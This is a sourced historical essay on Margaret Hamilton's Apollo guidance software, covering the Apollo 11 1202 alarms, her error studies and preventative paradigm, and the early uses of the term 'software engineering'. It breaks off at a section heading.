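# Margaret Hamilton's Apollo flight software as a model for AI safety engineering

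## What did Margaret Hamilton do on Apollo, and what did she conclude about errors?

Margaret Hamilton (1936–2026) was an American computer scientist who led the programming of flight software for the Apollo moon missions at the Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She argued that building software was a branch of engineering, though few of the engineers around her agreed at the time. She spent the rest of her career working on methods for keeping errors out of programs. She died on 30 September 2026 at age 90 (Liberty, 2026, *Margaret Hamilton, computing pioneer who led software development for the Apollo program*).

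People concerned with AI safety might cite Hamilton because her career looks like a precedent. Apollo's programmers started with no courses and no agreed standards, and astronauts' lives depended on their code. Within about a decade they had formal releases, several levels of testing and a study of their own mistakes. The precedent's usefulness depends partly on what Hamilton and her colleagues did, which popular accounts describe imprecisely.

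### The laboratory and its computer

The Instrumentation Laboratory won the first major contract of the Apollo program in August 1961, 76 days after President Kennedy committed the country to a lunar landing (Johnson and Giller, 1971, *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*). The laboratory was to build the system that guided and steered the spacecraft, with the Apollo Guidance Computer at its centre. Each mission to the lunar surface carried two of these computers, one in the command module, which took the crew to lunar orbit and home, and one in the lunar module, which landed.

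The computer had about 36,000 words of fixed memory and 2,000 of erasable memory, a word being its basic unit of storage. Workers at the contractor Raytheon made the fixed memory, called "rope", by weaving wires through magnetic cores. The wiring encoded the program, so nobody could rewrite it in flight. Erasable memory was so scarce that programs shared locations, on the assumption that no two would need the same one at the same time.

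The laboratory wrote a separate program for each spacecraft. COLOSSUS ran in the command module from Apollo 8 to Apollo 17, according to Virtual AGC, a volunteer project that transcribes and simulates the original code. LUMINARY ran in the lunar module. Both programs shared "systems software", which handled displays, restarts and the relations between all the other routines.

### What she led and what others built

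Hamilton earned a mathematics degree in 1958 and went to MIT the next year, where she wrote weather-prediction programs for Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory. Around 1961 she moved to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to work on SAGE, an air-defence system whose computer searched radar data for enemy aircraft. Hamilton (2018) recalled in *What the Errors Tell Us* that when a program crashed on that computer, noises like sirens and foghorns sounded through the building and people came running to see whose program it was.

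Sources disagree about when Hamilton moved to Apollo. The computer scientist Jesse Dunietz, in Nautilus' *Why Did Obama Just Honor Bug-free Software?*, gives 1961, which is the year of the laboratory's contract and roughly the year she started on SAGE. ABC News' *Margaret Hamilton, who led a software team for NASA's Apollo program* (2026) puts the move in the mid-1960s, which fits her own memory better. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Margaret Hamilton* (2017), she described a meeting in about 1966 at which colleagues still regarded her as a beginner. Her account also makes it hard to accept Physics Today's *Margaret Hamilton* (2016), which says she was in charge of the navigation and landing software by 1965.

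Hamilton began on uncrewed missions. Her seniors gave her the program that would run if a particular mission aborted, because they were certain the mission would never abort, and she named it "ForgetIt". It did abort, and she became the person who could explain what the computer had done. She then took charge of the systems software, later the command module program as well, and around the time of Apollo 8, in December 1968, all the onboard flight software.

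The record from the time is thinner on that last step. The Apollo 11 command module listing, transcribed in Virtual AGC's *Source Code*, shows that Hamilton submitted the program on 28 March 1969 as "Colossus Programming Leader". Six managers approved it, including Fred Martin, the COLOSSUS project manager, and Ralph Ragan, the laboratory's deputy director. The lunar module listing, also in *Source Code*, has the contract details on its opening page but no names. George Cherry signed as LUMINARY project director in August 1969.

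MIT's obituary nonetheless credits her with leading both flight software teams, "and more than 400 people". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the laboratory used matrix management, as Hamilton (2019) explained in *The Apollo On-Board Flight Software*. Line managers ran groups of specialists, such as the programmers, while project managers for each spacecraft dealt with NASA. Cherry could therefore direct the LUMINARY project while Hamilton supervised people who programmed for it. An Associated Press caption to a photograph of 25 November 1969, reprinted by ABC News, also describes her as head of the group that programmed the landing of Intrepid, the Apollo 12 lunar module. A press caption is weak evidence of who held which role, though, and her leadership of COLOSSUS is much better documented than her leadership of LUMINARY.

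The figure of 400 also needs qualification, because Hamilton told the Computer History Museum that her own group peaked at about 100 people, around Apollo 8 and Apollo 11. Another 300 to 400 people from other groups, whom she called "guests", submitted code. The guests did not work for her, though her team took over their code once it entered a release.

People other than Hamilton created much of the software the computer ran. Hal Laning designed the Executive, the part of the operating system that ran waiting jobs in order of priority. Charles Muntz built the Interpreter, which let programmers write navigation mathematics in compact instructions. Don Eyles programmed the lunar landing. In her 2019 statement, Hamilton credited the operating system to "the hardware people".

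Hamilton claimed to have personally written the priority displays. In about 1966 she began to worry that a crew might keep reading and keying in data, unaware of a developing emergency, because the software could not interrupt their display. Hardware engineers objected that the necessary equipment was not switched on throughout the mission and might not survive if it were, but a couple of days later they agreed to leave it on. The systems programmers then found a harder problem. If an astronaut was answering the old display when an emergency message replaced it, the computer would treat his reply as a response to the emergency message. Hamilton proposed that astronauts count to five before answering a priority display, and mission planners in Houston added this rule to the crews' procedures. The displays later became famous through the 1201 and 1202 alarms of the Apollo 11 landing.

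### How the team worked

For each mission, each spacecraft's program had a caretaker, formally the "assembly control supervisor" and informally the "rope mother". This person read all the code submitted, through every release, looking for broken coding rules and pieces that did not fit together. Hamilton said the idea was not hers. In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Different Programming Styles* (2001), a recorded discussion among Apollo veterans, Alex Kosmala called himself the "inaugural rope mother".

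Martin's account of the job is less orderly than Hamilton's. Separate groups had written the launch, engine-firing, navigation and re-entry sections, and he had to combine them. One group expected a change in velocity and received it in the wrong units and scaling. Martin remembered that there were no programming standards and was surprised that they had not had more such errors. Peter Peck began controlling who could change a revision because he thought somebody should, although nobody had appointed him to do so.

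The strict rules and formal procedures that Hamilton later described seem to belong to a later stage of the same project, and Kosmala agreed that discipline improved. By then, code submitted from outside her team became the team's property and had to meet its rules. The team issued releases daily and documented the reason for each change.

Many of the rules came from accidents. Programmers used to write instructions such as "jump eight places ahead", and when somebody inserted a new punched card into the deck, the jump could lead to the wrong instruction. The team started naming the destinations instead. Another time, Hamilton put a change into the shared systems software, and everyone's program stopped working. After that, the team put changes into an offline version first.

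In her 2019 statement, Hamilton counted six formal levels of testing. Nobody could fly to the moon to try out a program, so the tests relied on simulation. Johnson and Giller list an all-digital simulator, a hybrid one, an engineering simulator and a systems test laboratory. Some runs used a real Apollo computer, and some had a person at the controls playing the astronaut. Hamilton told the Computer History Museum that if the simulator was wrong, programmers might "correct" flight software that had been right.

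### P01 and Apollo 8

Hamilton often took her young daughter, Lauren, to the laboratory at night and on weekends. Lauren watched her mother play astronaut in a hardware simulation, wanted a turn, and began pressing keys until the simulated mission crashed. Hamilton found that Lauren had selected P01, the program that prepared the spacecraft for launch, in the middle of the flight. P01 used the same erasable memory as the navigation program and overwrote its data.

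Hamilton proposed code that would block P01 during flight. Project managers or NASA officials, she was not sure which, rejected the idea. They did not want extra code and told her astronauts would never make such a mistake. She got permission only for a program note in the documentation that read "do not select P01 during flight".

On Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to the moon, Jim Lovell did exactly that. He was taking navigation sightings and, as Hamilton remembered it, meant to enter star 1 but entered P01. She was in the laboratory's communications room, going through the bound listings with two colleagues, and recognised what she called "the Lauren bug". The computer kept running, but it had lost the navigation data, which took a while to restore. Her managers let her add the protection for the next mission.

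Hamilton is the only source for the details of the argument beforehand. She told the story almost fifty years later and warned that she might have some things mixed up. Even so, it is a good example of how a hazard can persist in a capable organisation. The simulation had exposed the fault and the remedy was known, but an untested belief about the system's users prevented the repair.

### The study of errors

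After the crewed missions, Hamilton had her group collect all the anomalies that testers had recorded during verification and validation (the checking of programs before flight) and sort them by cause. The sorting was awkward because some forms listed only "bug" under "reason for error".

She told the Computer History Museum that 73 percent of the errors were interface errors, which are faults in how parts of a system fit together, such as conflicts over data, timing or priority. Kosmala's units and the memory that P01 overwrote are both examples. She also said that people had found 44 percent of the errors by reading the code, a practice the laboratory jokingly called the "Augekugel method", from German for eyeball. The two percentages overlap because the first describes the type of error and the second how it was found. She did not remember the exact figure for errors that could have stayed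 hidden and surfaced later, but she recalled that it was a high proportion. She maintained, though, that no software errors were known to have occurred in flight.

Neither the oral history nor her 2018 article gives the number of errors in the sample, and the people who classified the errors had helped make them. The figure also grew in later accounts. By 2018 Hamilton was writing that interface errors were "at least 75%" of all errors, and NASA's *Error-free Software*, an article on commercial uses of the agency's technology, reports that her company's product could eliminate at least 75 percent of software-related errors. Basing that claim on the Apollo study means assuming that other projects fail the way Apollo did. But Apollo had hundreds of contributors writing for a tiny shared memory, conditions likely to produce unusually many interface errors.

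After the study, Hamilton wanted a way of defining systems in which most errors could not be expressed at all. She called this the preventative paradigm, or "development before the fact", in contrast to ordinary development, which in her view lets errors in and then has people look for them. Her group derived six axioms about control from the Apollo errors, covering which part of a system may invoke which, who has access to what data, and what takes precedence. The US Navy then phoned to ask whether she would build a specification language on these axioms. She agreed, although she didn't know what a specification language was and the Navy was hoping she did.

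In 1976 Hamilton founded Higher Order Software with Saydean Zeldin (Williford, 2026, *Margaret Hamilton*), and she ran it until 1984. In 1986 she started Hamilton Technologies, which developed the Universal Systems Language (USL) and 001, a set of tools that generate code from USL definitions.

Kosmala's velocity problem can show how such a definition works. Take a function called Manoeuvre with two parts (the names are invented): Plan calculates the change in velocity that the spacecraft needs, and Burn fires the engine to produce it. On Apollo, different groups might write the two parts, and the computer had no record of whether the number passing between them meant feet or metres per second. A USL designer begins with Manoeuvre itself and draws two maps:

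- A function map shows that Burn depends on Plan, a relation called a Join. Burn's input has to be Plan's output.
- A type map shows what kind of thing that output is, and which operations are allowed on it.

If the designer has declared feet per second and metres per second as different types, then before any code exists the analyser can reject a definition in which Plan produces one and Burn takes the other. The structure of the maps also determines priorities, which Apollo's programmers had to assign by hand.

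### How well it worked

Hamilton's best evidence was a competition run for the US Department of Defense, which she called the "shootout". Three vendors reached the final stage. By her account, all three got through the requirements, two produced specifications, and only her company generated working code within the time limit, first in C and then in Ada, which the sponsors wanted. She guessed that this was in 1994, but the final report she cites from the department's tools experiment is dated October 1992. She also cites studies from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, and says that outside observers or the sponsoring agency refereed each comparison. The shootout is decent evidence that the tools could turn a definition into a running program, but much weaker evidence of how often such programs went wrong over years of use.

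NASA acknowledged, in the same article that promoted her product, that many engineers thought error-free software was an impossible goal. In Nautilus, Dunietz objected more specifically that USL shows only that a program does not contradict itself, which many easier languages also check. He wrote that USL cannot describe what the program is supposed to achieve. For example, a self-driving car's software may be perfectly consistent even if it makes the car accelerate at every stop sign.

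Hamilton conceded much of this. She told the Computer History Museum that her method reduced testing to the question of what the user intended. If the user asked for the wrong thing, she said, "you couldn't do anything about it", though she thought more was possible there. In the Manoeuvre example, a wrong formula inside Plan would pass every check on the interface. Similarly, her method could have caught only part of the P01 problem. A definition that tracked who controlled each piece of memory could have exposed the clash between the pre-launch and navigation programs. But the managers had decided that no astronaut would select P01 in flight, and a specification written to their wishes would have included that decision.

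The method never became common practice. Hamilton blamed the retraining it required, and recalled the head of an IBM software group in Toronto telling her that he would have to change the ways of 2,000 people. Dunietz thought that most programmers preferred to put a program together quickly and alter it as they went, and that many deliberately chose languages that don't check the connections between parts.

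## What happened inside the computer when the 1202 alarms sounded?

On 20 July 1969, a little over five minutes after Apollo 11's lunar module lit its engine to descend, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin got a program alarm with the code 1202. Four more alarms followed before they landed. Many people have credited the computer with saving the landing by discarding its less important work. Smithsonian magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, for example, says the computer "started dropping unnecessary programs".

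The people responsible for the software gave a different account. George Cherry, the LUMINARY project director, explained the alarms in a letter to NASA on 4 August 1969, *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969). Don Eyles, who programmed the landing, described the same events much later. They agree on almost everything that happened inside the computer, but less on why it happened.

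### How the computer shared its time

The computer had one processor, so it could run only one job at a time. Programmers gave each job a priority number. If a job with a higher number came along, the Executive suspended the running job and returned to it later. An alternative was to give every function a fixed slice of time, but Eyles (2004) pointed out in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* that such a system breaks down completely as soon as one function overruns its slice.

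Each job held a core set, 12 registers of erasable memory, from start to finish so that its partial results were kept if it was suspended. Jobs that did vector and matrix calculations also held a VAC ("vector accumulator") area of 43 registers. The lunar module's computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas. The Executive raised alarm 1202 if a program requested a job when no core set was free, and alarm 1201 if the job needed a VAC area and none was free.

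One long job, SERVICER, did most of the work of landing. A short routine read the accelerometers, requested a new SERVICER job and scheduled itself to run again two seconds later. SERVICER updated the spacecraft's position and velocity, calculated the guidance, sent commands to the engine and autopilot, and finally refreshed the display. It had the lowest priority of any job in the landing because it took so long. Brief jobs, such as reading the landing radar, could interrupt it without delaying it much.

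The routine ran by the clock, so it requested the next SERVICER even if the last one had not finished. An unfinished SERVICER kept its core set and VAC area, and the new one took another of each. Cherry called this a well-understood danger, and his programmers thought they had guarded against it.

### Where the time went

The time went to the rendezvous radar, which the crew did not need for landing. It measured the direction of the command module, so that the lunar module could find its way back. Two counters in the computer followed the angles of the radar's antenna, and each pulse that changed a counter cost the processor one memory cycle of 11.72 microseconds. During the descent both counters ran at or near their maximum rate of 6,400 pulses a second, although the antenna was not really moving. Cherry's sum was:

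2 × 6,400 pulses per second × 11.72 microseconds = 0.15 seconds lost in every second

The counters used about 0.3 seconds of each two-second cycle. Cherry's team had adjusted the landing program until it could tolerate an unexplained loss of about 10 percent, or 0.2 seconds per cycle.

The computer probably lost slightly less than 15 percent of its time to the radar signals. Engineers at Grumman, which built the lunar module, reproduced the fault in August 1969 by feeding false radar signals to a computer running the Apollo 11 program. Tillman (1969), in *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface*, reported seven alarms in a pattern close to the one in flight. Tillman estimated the loss at 13 percent because the counters sometimes slowed as they reversed direction.

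The lower figure fits the timing better. According to Eyles, the program had about 13 percent of the computer's time to spare once it was using landing radar data, and 10 percent or less when the crew added a monitor display. At 304 seconds into the burn, Aldrin added one by keying in Verb 16 Noun 68, which showed the difference between the radar's altitude and the computer's estimate. The first alarm came 12 seconds later. When he called up the display again, another alarm followed in about ten seconds. "It appears to come up when we have a 1668 up," he told Houston.

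| Seconds after the burn began | Alarm | What ran out | Phase of landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 1202 | Core sets | Braking (P63) |
| 356 | 1202 | Core sets | Braking (P63) |
| 552 | 1201 | VAC areas | Visibility (P64) |
| 578 | 1202 | Core sets | Visibility (P64) |
| 594 | 1202 | Core sets | Visibility (P64) |

Cherry's best clue was the single 1201 alarm. Only three kinds of job in the landing used a VAC area, and there were five areas, so the computer could have run out only if it was holding several copies of the same job. SERVICER was the obvious candidate. Tillman thought the evidence supported Cherry. Of the other two kinds, the one that repositioned the landing radar had done so about 40 seconds before the 1201 and could have contributed little. Tillman did not rule out the other, which ran the display, because it did need a VAC area at that point.

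The rendezvous radar's pulses took processor time directly, without scheduling any jobs, and the jobs that piled up were legitimate ones. In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, Adler (1998), who had programmed other engine burns for the lunar module, instead recalled repeated rendezvous radar jobs filling the core sets. He also thought there were seven core sets, which was the number in the command module's program.

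### What a restart did

When the Executive ran out of space, it triggered a restart. About a year before the flight, Eyles and his colleagues had been given what must have seemed an outrageous request: to write the landing software so that somebody could switch the computer off and on again without interrupting the landing. They did it by having programs record safe points, or waypoints, as they ran. Eyles illustrated the idea with three lines:

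```
NEW_X = X + 1
register waypoint
X = NEW_X
```

Suppose X starts at 5 and the computer restarts just after the last line, when X has become 6. The computer goes back to the waypoint and sets X to 6 again, which does no harm. Without the waypoint, it would go back to the top, add 1 to 6 and get 7. In a navigation program, that kind of mistake could count the same change in velocity twice.

Copps (1968), in *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer*, described the restart scheme eleven months before the landing. A restart emptied the queue of jobs, then used stored pointers to find which programs to resume and where. It was mainly meant for recovering from hardware faults such as a dip in power, but Copps also expected it to clear a temporary overload, particularly one that an astronaut had helped to cause by calling up an auxiliary routine. The programmers had deliberately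 left those routines unprotected, so a restart would not resume them. The protection took up about 4 percent of the fixed memory and required a lot of testing. The laboratory's simulator had a button that restarted the computer, and Eyles and his colleagues sometimes pressed it at random to look for more bugs.

A restart discarded old, unfinished copies of SERVICER, along with anything the programmers had not marked for resumption. Contrary to the popular account, it did not choose what to drop by priority. Aldrin's monitor display was among the unprotected work, even though the job that ran it had a higher priority than SERVICER. Cherry considered a design in which the Executive would kill the waiting job with the lowest priority, but he rejected it because the Executive "might be making mission affecting decisions". SERVICER was crucial despite its low priority, and a computer that dropped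 its lowest-priority work would have dropped the landing guidance.

In the braking phase, each restart ended the overload by clearing the backlog and removing the display that had triggered it. In the visibility phase, the program also had to let Armstrong move the landing site, and the essential work alone left a margin of less than 10 percent. A restart could still clear the queue, but there was no optional work to remove, so the queue filled up again, triggering three alarms in 42 seconds.

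Even so, the spacecraft kept flying properly. Tillman suggested that the restarts helped a little by abandoning an occasional cycle of work, much as if SERVICER had been running slightly less often. About nine seconds after the last alarm, Armstrong switched the autopilot to a mode in which he controlled the module's attitude himself, because he wanted to fly over a crater full of boulders. This reduced the load, which fell further twelve seconds later when he also took control of the rate of descent. The absence of further alarms was partly luck, since in Grumman's simulation one more 1202 sounded even after the pilot had made the same change.

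The overloads were less harmless than the outcome suggests. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance, later found that if the load fluctuated, an unfinished run of SERVICER could resume before a restart removed it and send the autopilot an out-of-date command. He had a fix ready for Apollo 13.

### What the crew saw

Hamilton wrote in 2019 that her priority displays interrupted the astronauts' normal displays just before the landing, offered them options for the emergency, and reminded them to return the radar switch to its correct position. The records from 1969 are hard to reconcile with this account. Eyles described a warning light and a return to the ordinary landing display. According to the log attached to Cherry's letter, Aldrin keyed in Verb 05 Noun 09, a request to see the alarm code, six seconds after the first alarm. (Eyles gives this as Verb 90 Noun 50, which looks like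 a slip.) If a priority display had already shown him the code, he would have had no reason to ask for it.

*Luminary 1D Program Notes* (Larson, 1970) lists seven priority displays in a later version of the lunar module's program, which ignored any reply to them for two seconds. The displays are for navigation and tracking, and none concerns an overload. Because the list covers a later version, it doesn't show which priority displays Apollo 11's program had.

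The radar switch is a stronger objection to Hamilton's account. Code 1202 meant "no core sets" and did not indicate that a radar was involved. Nobody told the crew to move the switch during the landing, because nobody had yet worked out that it mattered. George Silver, an MIT engineer watching on television at home, realised that something was using up computer time and remembered seeing the rendezvous radar do this in a test. He got through to MIT's representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the astronauts were due to leave the moon. Hamilton's displays were real and she had good reasons for building them, but it is doubtful that during this landing they did what she described.

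### How Houston decided to continue

Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Mission Control, had to decide whether to continue the landing. Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT supported him from a back room. Garman said "go", and Larson gave a thumbs-up. Larson later said he had been too scared to speak. Bales passed the answer to the flight director, Gene Kranz, and Charlie Duke radioed it to the crew. The whole process took about half a minute. The programmers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were also listening, but events moved too fast for them to contribute.

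Half a minute was long enough only because Garman and his colleagues had quickly studied every alarm the computer could raise, after a simulation ended in an abort a few weeks before the flight. Garman had the pencilled results under the Plexiglas on his console during the landing, as a photograph in NASA Office of Logic Design's *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* (2005) shows. Their rule for a 1202 was to continue unless the alarm came too often or the spacecraft left its planned path.

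Bales and Garman did not know what was overloading the computer, and the rule did not require them to. They needed to know that restarts worked, which MIT had tested at length, and to check that this one was working, which they could do from the trajectory. For instance, the engine throttled down exactly on time in the braking phase, and it would not have done so if guidance had been failing. The other half of the rule must have been harder to apply by the end, when there were three alarms in 42 seconds, the last at 770 feet.

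Armstrong said afterwards that he should have been studying the landing site as the descent continued, but that the alarms had kept most of his attention inside the cockpit.

### Rival accounts of the cause

Hamilton attributed the overload to a radar switch "left in the wrong position", but the crew had not made a mistake. Cherry's letter shows that they were following their checklist when they put the switch in that position just before starting the landing program. The laboratory had not known how this would affect the computer.

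Eyles once blamed the checklist himself but later changed his mind. He argued that the setting was meant to keep the radar warm in case of an abort and stop its antenna from moving, and that it should have been harmless. He traced the fault to a document that defined the electrical connection between MIT's guidance system and a Grumman control unit. Each had an alternating supply at 800 cycles a second. The document required the two supplies to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in phase, with their peaks coinciding. The gap between the peaks depended on exactly when the crew switched the computer on. With the radar switch in that setting, the radar's angle sensors drew on one supply while the converter that read them used the other as its reference. On Apollo 11 the mismatch was bad enough that the converter could not settle on any angle, and it drove the counters continuously.

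Recent hardware tests suggest that Eyles identified the right connection but the wrong fault. Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of an Apollo Guidance Computer, built a test rig around one of the original converters and published its design as thewonderidiot, in *CDU Tools and Simulation*. In an April 2026 reply to the online discussion *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (henrygarner, 2026), he wrote that the bigger problem was voltage, with one supply at 28 volts and the other at 15. *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, 2026) adds that Stewart reproduced the oscillation seen in Apollo 11's telemetry with no phase difference.

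Stewart calls this initial testing, so it is too early to rule out the phase explanation. Cherry had already mentioned the 15-volt signal in 1969 but thought its random phase was what mattered, and Eyles wrote as though both supplies were at 28 volts.

On any of these accounts, somebody could have prevented the alarms with information that already existed. Eyles relates that engineers found the electrical problem while testing the first lunar module at the launch site before its flight in January 1968. They documented it, but nobody corrected it. Cherry wrote that the people who knew about the radar connection and those who knew what a 15 percent loss of computer time would do to the landing "never got together on the subject."

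A variable guidance period could also have made the landing program less vulnerable to lost time from any source. In November 1968 the laboratory formally proposed one, in which each SERVICER would start when the last one finished. Tillman noted that reviewers rejected the proposal on 21 January 1969. The design did make it harder to verify that the spacecraft would be stable. Eyles and his colleagues later got it working and showed that it withstood very large losses of time, but it never flew.

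The immediate repair was simple. Three days after the landing, Eyles wrote up a change that held the radar counters at zero whenever the computer was not using them. Cherry was more worried about the next problem of this kind, which nobody yet knew about. He proposed five steps:

1. Hold "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff.
2. Have hardware staff give lectures to the programmers.
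3. Review whether the simulator was good enough for checking missions.
4. Have hardware staff go through the crew's checklist, which he thought could have prevented the alarms.
5. Insist that anyone who knew of a peculiarity in the hardware, the software or the connection between them write it down in the proper place and tell the people concerned.

Only the third step concerns a tool, the simulator. Cherry admitted that it would have exposed the overload if it had sent the false radar pulses. He set up a board to control changes to the simulator and hoped to include hardware staff on it. The second half of the fifth step probably matters most, because engineers had already written this fault down.

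### Were there really no software errors in flight?

The 1202 alarms can be reconciled with Hamilton's claim that no software errors were known to have occurred on any Apollo flight, because the trouble began in the hardware. Other episodes are harder to reconcile with it.

The first lunar module flew without a crew. Seconds after its descent engine started, a check inside SERVICER shut it down as failed, though it was only slow to build up thrust. Engineers worried about a leaky valve had delayed arming the engine, so the fuel had further to travel. Eyles wrote that the programmers could easily have made the check wait longer, "but nobody told us".

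The second episode came closer to ruining the first landing than most accounts of Apollo 11 suggest. After Apollo 12, Tillman noticed in the telemetry from both landings that the engine's thrust had swung by about 25 percent from peak to peak. Klumpp found two causes. The accelerometers sat about four feet in front of the module's centre of mass, so when the module tilted quickly, the software registered the movement as a change in vertical speed. The throttle program then made the swings worse because it allowed too much time for the engine to respond to a command. The official document gave this delay as 0.3 seconds, and Eyles had allowed for 0.2 because that seemed to be enough in simulations. But the engine had since been improved without anyone updating the document, and the true delay was about 0.075 seconds, so the software overcorrected and the throttle was barely stable.

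Klumpp's analysis also showed that the throttle would have been unstable with the documented figure of 0.3. Eyles concluded that Apollo 11 would have had to abort if he had followed the document, and he invited someone with no personal stake to check the mathematics.

In both cases the code did what its programmers intended, but it used numbers that did not match the engine. Hamilton's own study counted mismatches of this kind as interface errors, and by that standard software errors did occur in flight. Her claim holds only if "software error" means a mistake within the code itself.

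A defect publicised in April 2026 was of that narrower kind. Henry Garner's company used the AI model Claude and a specification language called Allium to examine the code that controlled the spacecraft's gyroscopes. Before adjusting the gyroscopes, a program set a lock so that no other program could use them. Because two instructions were missing, the program exited without releasing the lock if an astronaut clamped the gyroscopes' platform during the adjustment. Garner imagined Michael Collins alone behind the moon in the command module, unable to realign his platform and with no alarm to indicate the cause.

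Within a day, corrections from Stewart and another Virtual AGC volunteer led him to revise the article. Changing to any other program, or restarting the same one, would have cleared the lock. If the lock persisted, jobs would have piled up behind it until the computer raised an overload alarm, much as on Apollo 11. Apollo's engineers had also found the defect during testing, and they fixed it between Apollo 14 and Apollo 15. Larson's notes of July 1970 describe the repeated alarms and give the keystrokes for recovery. The fault therefore flew on several missions, in both spacecraft, but neither Stewart nor Garner reports that any crew triggered it.

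## Did Hamilton coin "software engineering", and did the field become a profession?

Other people had used the term "software engineering" in print by 1962, although many tributes credit Hamilton with coining it. She used it for the Apollo programmers' work and may have arrived at it on her own.

### Hamilton's account

Hamilton told the Computer History Museum that programmers at the Instrumentation Laboratory were "kind of like second-class citizens". While running simulations, she noticed that hardware and software designs looked alike, and she suggested calling one part of the system hardware engineering and the other software engineering. "There's Margaret again with her software engineering" became a running joke among the engineers. In *Interview with Margaret H. Hamilton*, she said she had wanted to give the software "legitimacy", so that the people building it would get the respect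 they were due. Eventually a senior hardware expert said in a big meeting that she was right.

She did not say when this happened. The Linda Hall Library dates her use of the term from 1968, but *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025) finds the chronology unclear. Misa's evidence for her account consists of recollections and tributes from 2017 and 2018. At a reunion of Apollo veterans, Hamilton said the laboratory had hired her to do "what they called programming", which people now called software engineering, "but not back then" (*Margaret Hamilton's introduction*, 2001). Her title on the Apollo 11 listing also referred to programming, not engineering.

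Hamilton was more careful than many of her admirers about claiming to have coined "software engineering". She said nobody at the laboratory had heard the term before, but that she couldn't rule out its use elsewhere. People at NASA told her nobody anywhere had used it before her, but they could only know about their own circle.

### Earlier uses in print

The computer scientist Brian Randell (2012), in *First uses of the term "Software Engineering"*, asked a mailing list of computing historians for early examples. Al Kossow replied with an interview from the May 1962 issue of Datamation, a trade magazine. In it, Walter Finke, president of Honeywell's computer division, explained why a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, had taken far more work than expected. His division had concluded that "software engineering, and we call it that" was the same kind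 of activity as hardware engineering, with continuous improvement as customers sent in reports. He had also given the programmers their own division, equal in rank to the engineers'. Finke made much the same argument as Hamilton, probably before she joined Apollo.

Ensmenger (2012), a historian of computing, found a September 1961 job advertisement in which RCA sought people for "advanced software development engineering". He didn't think RCA was trying to shape a new discipline, because it seemed to call all its open positions engineering.

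Halbrecht Associates offered "software engineering" in a June 1965 trade directory, according to The Shape of Code's *First use of* (2018), a blog post on the history of computing terms. Randell recalled that J. Presper Eckert, one of the designers of the early computer ENIAC, told a 1965 conference that programming would become manageable only when people could refer to it as software engineering.

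Anthony Oettinger, president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), used the term in an August 1966 letter to its members, asking them to see themselves as "members of an engineering profession, be it hardware engineering or software engineering". Bertrand Meyer argued in *The origin of "software engineering"* that the surrounding paragraph shows Oettinger chose the words deliberately. The letter was hard to find for years because ACM's digital archive had left it out. Meyer (2018) writes in *I didn't make it up…* that the archive added it only after he asked.

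So Hamilton was not the first to use the phrase. She could plausibly have come up with it independently, since she worked among hardware engineers and wanted programmers to have the same standing. She may also have picked it up from somebody who had read Oettinger's letter, but no document shows which happened.

A conference that the NATO Science Committee held in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968 did much more to spread the term. Misa suggests that Hamilton's influence after the moon landing might have helped sustain it until the first International Conference on Software Engineering in 1976. He offers no direct evidence, and notes that she apparently wrote none of that conference's papers between 1976 and 2010.

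### What the NATO conference was for

A NATO study group recommended the conference in late 1967. According to the official report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the organisers chose the phrase to be "provocative". It implied that software needed the kind of theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that established branches of engineering had. The report does not record who thought of the phrase. In *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* (1996), Randell said he believed it was Fritz Bauer, the conference chairman. In 2012 Randell stressed that the organisers had meant to express a need, not to claim that such a discipline existed.

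More than fifty people from eleven countries attended, about half of them from companies. They worried most about large systems. One participant cited a statement that IBM's operating system OS/360 had cost over $50 million a year to prepare and taken at least 5,000 man-years. Another, Harr, reported that programmers on a project to build electronic telephone exchanges had produced 515 words of program per man-year, from design through testing, for the software that operated the exchange, compared with 2,230 for the project's compiler.

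Some participants thought the alarm was excessive. Buxton said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well, and Kolence saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs. The report includes a warning that it tends to understate the field's achievements. Historians still disagree about how much a "software crisis" contributed to the conference. Misa cites Janet Abbate and Ensmenger as supporting the link and Thomas Haigh as disputing it.

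Perhaps most usefully, David observed that estimates were often accurate to within 10 to 30 percent when a software task resembled earlier ones. He said that tasks involving novel ideas carried risks nobody could calculate, as happens in any field without a firm theoretical base.

### Shaw's measure of an engineering discipline

In her 1990 article *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, the computer scientist Mary Shaw described how engineering disciplines develop. In her account, a field begins as a craft, in which talented people work by intuition and pass on their knowledge informally. When demand grows, production needs established procedures, trained workers and control of costs, and the craft becomes a commercial practice. Practitioners then meet problems that procedure alone can't solve. If science supplies answers, educated practitioners can analyse a design before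 they build it, and Shaw called this stage professional engineering.

The process can take centuries. In Misa's summary of her examples, civil engineering reached the commercial stage with the Romans but had no complete analysis of bridges until about 1850. Chemical engineering had a commercial process for making alkali in 1790 and became a professional discipline between about 1890 and 1915.

Shaw thought software had reached the commercial stage only in the 1980s, with methods for organising development. She found isolated examples of professional engineering, such as compilers. The theory of formal grammars lets a compiler writer describe a language's syntax precisely and generate the part of the compiler that reads code in that language. Most programmers had no comparable theory for their problems.

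By this measure, Hamilton's team had moved Apollo's software development from craft towards established procedure. The team's coding rules and daily releases recorded what had gone wrong before, but they did not provide a theory that could predict failures. Hamilton later tried to develop one with her preventative paradigm.

Shaw measures a field by what its practitioners know. A field can also acquire degrees, professional codes and licences, and software engineering had several of these before it had much of the science.

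### Degrees and a body of knowledge

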